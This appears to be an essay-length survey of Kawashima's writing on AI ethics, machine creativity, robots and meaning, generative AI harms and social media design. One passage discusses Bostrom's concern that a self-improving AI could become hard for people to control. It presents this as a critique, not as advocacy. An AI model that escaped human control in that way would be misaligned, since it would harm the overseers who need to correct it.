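Kawashima's argument is about who answers for a decision, so greater accuracy doesn't defeat it. A doctor can follow an AI's diagnosis and still take responsibility for the treatment. The problem arises when the human has no real chance to disagree. A clerk who must approve hundreds of automated decisions a day would take the blame for them without controlling them. Human intervention means little unless the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to refuse.

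### The books and their reception

*AI Ethics* (AI倫理, 2019), by Nishigaki and Kawashima, was written for general readers. It criticises the idea of a "singularity", a point at which computers far surpass the human mind, and discusses self-driving cars, surveillance and AI-made art. Its account of ethics starts with individuals, who each form moral views by living a life that nobody else can live, and who combine these views into shared social norms through empathy. Engineers can design AI to follow these norms, but Nishigaki and Kawashima concede that when a program keeps learning, even its designers may struggle to check whether it follows them.

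Seiichiro Sakurai of Meiji Gakuin University responded within a year in *AI and Ethics* (AIと倫理, 2020). He accepted the framework and asked what it required of people who use AI as a tool. He thought the urgent danger was people misusing specialised systems, for example by choosing training data to their own advantage or following recommendations without thinking. He therefore wanted ethics training for business leaders and politicians, and wanted ordinary users to monitor the data that administrators feed into AI. The second demand is hard to meet because users rarely see that data.

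Sakurai disagreed with the book mainly about language. Nishigaki had argued that computers do not interpret meaning through a body, so they could give little more than routine replies and could not translate novels. Sakurai replied that representing words as lists of numbers might bring machines closer to human meaning, and he expected their answers to become more human. Today's chatbots show that he was right about the answers, but Nishigaki's argument about bodies still bears on whether the machines understand what they write.

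Sakurai's response reveals little about Kawashima's share of the book. Sakurai credits the ideas to Nishigaki throughout and misspells Kawashima's surname. The book was still being cited in January 2026, when Tanibe (2026) referred to it on the ethical, legal and social issues around AI in *Public expectations of the judgment of artificial intelligence in a situation of normative conflict*. Tanibe surveyed 221 people online about what they expect AI to do when norms conflict, as when most drivers exceed the speed limit. Neither work is a critical review of the book.

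*Ethics of Future Technology* probably came out around January 2021. The publisher's sample of the introduction dates from that month, and in July 2020 Kawashima had promised a scholarly book by March 2021. An article with the same title appeared in the magazine *Gendai Shisō* (現代思想) in 2020, which may cause confusion about the date.

The book places forecasts of superintelligence in a long history of wanting to make artificial life, from the golem of Jewish folklore to *Astro Boy*. Kawashima argues that this old wish gained a scientific form from the view of people as information processors, which the objection to Floridi also targets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would match a human brain by 2029, and that by 2045 a computer costing about $1,000 would match all human brains combined. For Kawashima, these dates depend on equating a brain with a processor and comparing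 their speeds. Kawashima expects similar forecasts to return as long as people equate the two, even if the current forecasts go out of fashion.

This helps explain why the forecasts are popular, but it does not address much of Bostrom's concern. Bostrom argues that an AI as intelligent as a human could improve itself until people found it hard to control. This danger does not depend on whether the machine is alive or resembles a brain. People could not react in time to the trading programs of 2010, which were far simpler than such an AI.

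## Generative AI, creativity and social media: the work since 2022

### From blame to credit

Kawashima's grant on AI, robots and cyborgs ended in March 2020, and a new one began the next month. Nami Ohi of Yamanashi Eiwa College, who had co-edited the 2014 collection on fundamental informatics, leads the new project, with Kawashima as the only co-investigator. The project's English title refers to "differences of sensitivity and creativity between humans and machines" (NII, *Ohi Nami*), but the Japanese title uses the word 異同, which covers similarities as well as differences (NII, *大井 奈美 Ohi Nami*).

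Kawashima had already argued that nobody can sensibly blame a machine when it does harm. Ohi and Kawashima then applied the same theory to machines that make things such as pictures, which raise the similar question of who deserves the credit.

Kawashima's interest in creativity also predates ChatGPT. In 2019 he and Yutaka Kubota (久保田裕) published *AI × Creativity* (AI×クリエイティビティ), a 112-page book. A publisher attached to two art universities released a revised edition, four pages longer, in 2023. NII credits the 2019 edition to Kawashima's own grant and the revised edition to Ohi's.

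The group began its "Information and Creativity" seminars in 2020 with a talk by Ohi on hierarchy and the evolution of systems. By the time Kawashima spoke at the eleventh meeting in 2023, the public could use image generators and chatbots. Ohi and Kawashima's *2022 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* cites Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT as reasons it had become more important to say how human and machine creativity differ.

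They argue that all living things have "radical creativity", the capacity to create themselves. Humans can also use this capacity to create other things, and the combination is "double creativity". Machines can create other things, but they lack radical creativity. A songwriter's body keeps rebuilding itself and one thought leads to another, and a song comes out of these processes. A music generator may produce an equally good song without creating itself.

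This fits the theory but uses "creativity" for two different things. A bacterium has radical creativity even though it cannot write a song, while even the most inventive computer has none. Kawashima had criticised Floridi for making the word "information" cover too much, and a critic could make the same objection here. The two adjectives help keep the meanings separate, but a reader who drops them could conclude that machines cannot be creative at all. Ohi and Kawashima do not conclude this, since they say that machines create other things.

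The project's other subject is sensibility. In 2024 Ohi published an article about Max Bense, a German philosopher who used Shannon's theory to try to make aesthetics mathematical. Bense built on a formula by the mathematician George Birkhoff, *M* = *O*/*C*, in which aesthetic value is order divided by complexity. Such a formula gives a picture the same score whoever looks at it. The title of Ohi's article proposes an information aesthetics based on life instead. If meaning is value for a living being, the same picture can matter much more to one viewer than to another.

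The pandemic delayed the group's travel. Ohi and Kawashima had planned an international meeting followed by a book, but then decided to work on both at once. The project's end date has moved from March 2026 to 2027, and NII does not yet list the joint book among its results.

### Can a robot mean anything?

Kawashima also wrote for books outside the project. He wrote the first chapter of *The Ethics of Coexisting with AI and Robots* (AI・ロボットと共存の倫理), which Nishigaki edited and Iwanami Shoten published in 2022. The chapter covers the continuity and discontinuity between humans and machines. In 2023 he contributed a chapter to *Liberty 2.0*, a collection edited by Keigo Komamura (駒村圭吾) on whether theories of freedom need updating.

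A third collection, *Future Society and the Boundaries of "Meaning"* (未来社会と「意味」の境界, 2023), put neocybernetics next to research by roboticists. Tadahiro Taniguchi (谷口忠大), a roboticist who studies how symbols emerge, is the first author and Kawashima is the second. The eleven authors also include Yohei Nishida, whose definition of information Kawashima had applied to spam in 2011.

In Taniguchi's field, researchers let a robot look at objects, handle them and listen to the sounds they make. A statistical program then groups objects that look, feel and sound alike, without being told what the groups are. Maracas might go in one group and soft toys in another. When a person talks about the objects, the robot learns which words go with which group. Several robots can also settle on shared words, which influence how each robot sorts the next object. Taniguchi calls the whole arrangement a symbol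 emergence system.

In both approaches, communication is not a transfer of meaning, and no participant has direct access to what the others perceive. The subtitle also mentions pragmatism, the philosophical tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign always needs an interpretation to connect it with its object.

They disagree about whether the interpreter has to be alive. If meaning comes from bodily experience and from using words with others, a robot with sensors can have some of it, and better robots can have more. Neocybernetics ties meaning to value for a living being, so on that view the maracas mean nothing to the robot, even though it sorted them correctly.

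A robot that learns the word "charger" because it has to find one whenever its battery runs low seems to have something at stake. A neocyberneticist can object that engineers decided that a low battery was bad. But animals did not choose to feel hunger either, since evolution gave it to them, so the origin of the goal can't be what matters. A better objection is that when an animal stops eating, its body breaks down, while a robot with a flat battery can sit undamaged on a shelf for a year. This difference is real, but it is harder to say whether meaning depends on it, and no experiment on how well robots learn words could settle that.

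### *Generative AI Society*

Kawashima brought these themes together in *Generative AI Society: From Disorderly Creativity to Ethical Creativity* (Wedge, October 2024). The publisher's flyer lists harms and gives the titles of an introduction and five chapters, but it does not summarize the argument. Readers can infer much of the argument from Kawashima's earlier work, because the middle chapters return to subjects from *Ethics of Future Technology* and NII lists the book as a product of the Ohi grant.

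The introduction is about a society that seeks creativity, and the first chapter discusses what creativity is. Psychologists usually call a thing creative if it is both new and useful. Generated images and texts can easily pass that test, which depends only on the product. The idea of radical creativity concerns the maker instead, which leads to the second chapter, on the "essential difference" between humans and machines. The matching chapter of 2020 had a more balanced title, which mentioned both sameness and difference. By 2024 machines could write and paint, so a list of abilities distinguished them from people even less well than before, and the argument had to rely more on self-production.

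The third chapter is about how people, technology and society change together. Kawashima had earlier described society and technology as working as one system, and warned that AI's involvement could give that system a "distorted autonomy" that shuts some people out. Hiring software, one of the flyer's cases, shows how this could happen. Amazon trained an experimental tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and abandoned it after it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". If Amazon had relied on the tool, the company would have hired more men and the next version would have learned from those decisions, so the bias would have continued even if nobody at the company wanted it.

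Kawashima also held that ethics at the level of the mind and at the level of society are distinct but depend on each other. A recruiter with no prejudice can still work in a system that discriminates, and that system will probably not change until some individuals object to it.

The fourth chapter is about building AI ethics. One rule would not be enough to address the harms listed on the flyer. If a chatbot keeps making discriminatory remarks, the company that runs it can correct it or switch it off. Nobody can do the same for electricity and water use, because each request uses very little and the damage comes from the total. The environmental harm is therefore a natural case for collective responsibility, which Kawashima had defended in 2019. The book's editor makes the related point that ordinary users may be taking part in large-scale exploitation without realising it.

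The flyer does not define "disorderly creativity", but these harms suggest that it means creating without regard for the people and surroundings it harms. On this reading, the term does not refer to how messy or experimental a work is, so even a tidy corporate logo could be disorderly.

Stable Diffusion is an example of the flyer's case of developers who train AI on artists' work without permission. Its developers trained it on a vast number of captioned images gathered from the web. Soon after its release in 2022, users found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, to a request produced pictures in his style, and his name became one of the most popular to add. The images were new and useful, so they were creative by the psychologists' test. Rutkowski had not agreed to any of this, received nothing, and had to compete with imitations of his own work.

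Much of this kind of training is lawful in Japan. Since 2019, Japanese copyright law has allowed developers to copy works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests, so Kawashima's complaint can't simply be that developers break the law. Ethical creativity, the aim set out in the final chapter, would presumably require them to consider the artists even when training is lawful, perhaps by asking permission, sharing revenue or refusing requests that name a living artist.

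Almost all creative work disadvantages somebody. Photography took business from portrait painters, and few people now think photographers should have held back. Ohi and Kawashima say their project should help build the values of an information society that respects life, but artists and users are both living beings. An image generator may threaten an illustrator's income and also allow someone who cannot hold a pencil to make pictures. Respect for life rules out ignoring either of them, but it doesn't determine how much the user owes the illustrator.

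The phrase "ethical creativity" seems to have come into the grant project's keywords from the book. It is absent from the keywords in the 2022 report and in NII's 2025 record, but appears in the 2026 version. At a conference in 2024, Kawashima, Nishida, Ohi and Tasuku Mukumoto (椋本輔) presented a paper on creativity and its relation to information ethics.

The book came out before AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. NII's list of Kawashima's work ends in 2025, so it includes no response to them. His theory can accommodate these results, because it allows machines to create things other than themselves, and a proof is such a thing. The results fit less well with the idea in the title of his 2023 seminar talk, that human creativity supports the creativity of machines. People wrote the mathematics the models learned from and often choose the problems, but when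 a model finds the decisive step itself, human support explains less of the result than it did when people wrote the rules.

If machines can produce better proofs and pictures than most people, radical creativity may matter most as a reason for people to keep making things. Struggling through a proof changes how a student thinks, and a computer can't replace that change by finding a shorter proof in seconds.

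### Talks and a book on social media

Kawashima spoke about the subject to people outside universities. In 2025, besides the training session for administrative scriveners, he gave an invited talk on creativity in a digital society to a consortium on creativity at work (はたらく人の創造性コンソーシアム). NII records only the titles of these talks, and it lists no policy work for 2025.

In 2026 Iwanami Shoten published *Ethical Design of Social Media: Rebuilding for the Future*, which Kawashima edited. It presents a study group's findings on how to design social media ethically, according to a Musashi University notice of 29 May 2026. The other contributors are Shun Sakamoto, Ryo Shiozaki, Hiromi Tanaka, Yuko Murakami, Yoshinori Sugiura, Atsushi Udagawa and Tadashi Takenouchi, who had joined Nishigaki in criticising Floridi's ethics in 2009.

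The book, whose title emphasises design, returns to the subject of Kawashima's doctorate. If online conversations shape what people write, as he argued in 2011, asking users to behave better has limited effect. A platform's designers have more influence over the direction of a conversation than any single user, because they decide which posts people see first and how easily people can share them.

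Musashi University names false information and defamation among the problems that led to the book, but gives none of the group's recommendations. Udagawa says that in his chapter he treats platforms as infrastructure and discusses what trust means in the "attention economy", where companies compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers. People rely on a large platform much as they rely on a railway, but a platform can earn more when anger keeps its users online. Any proposal for ethical design has to deal with that incentive, because a company may lose money by calming its users down.
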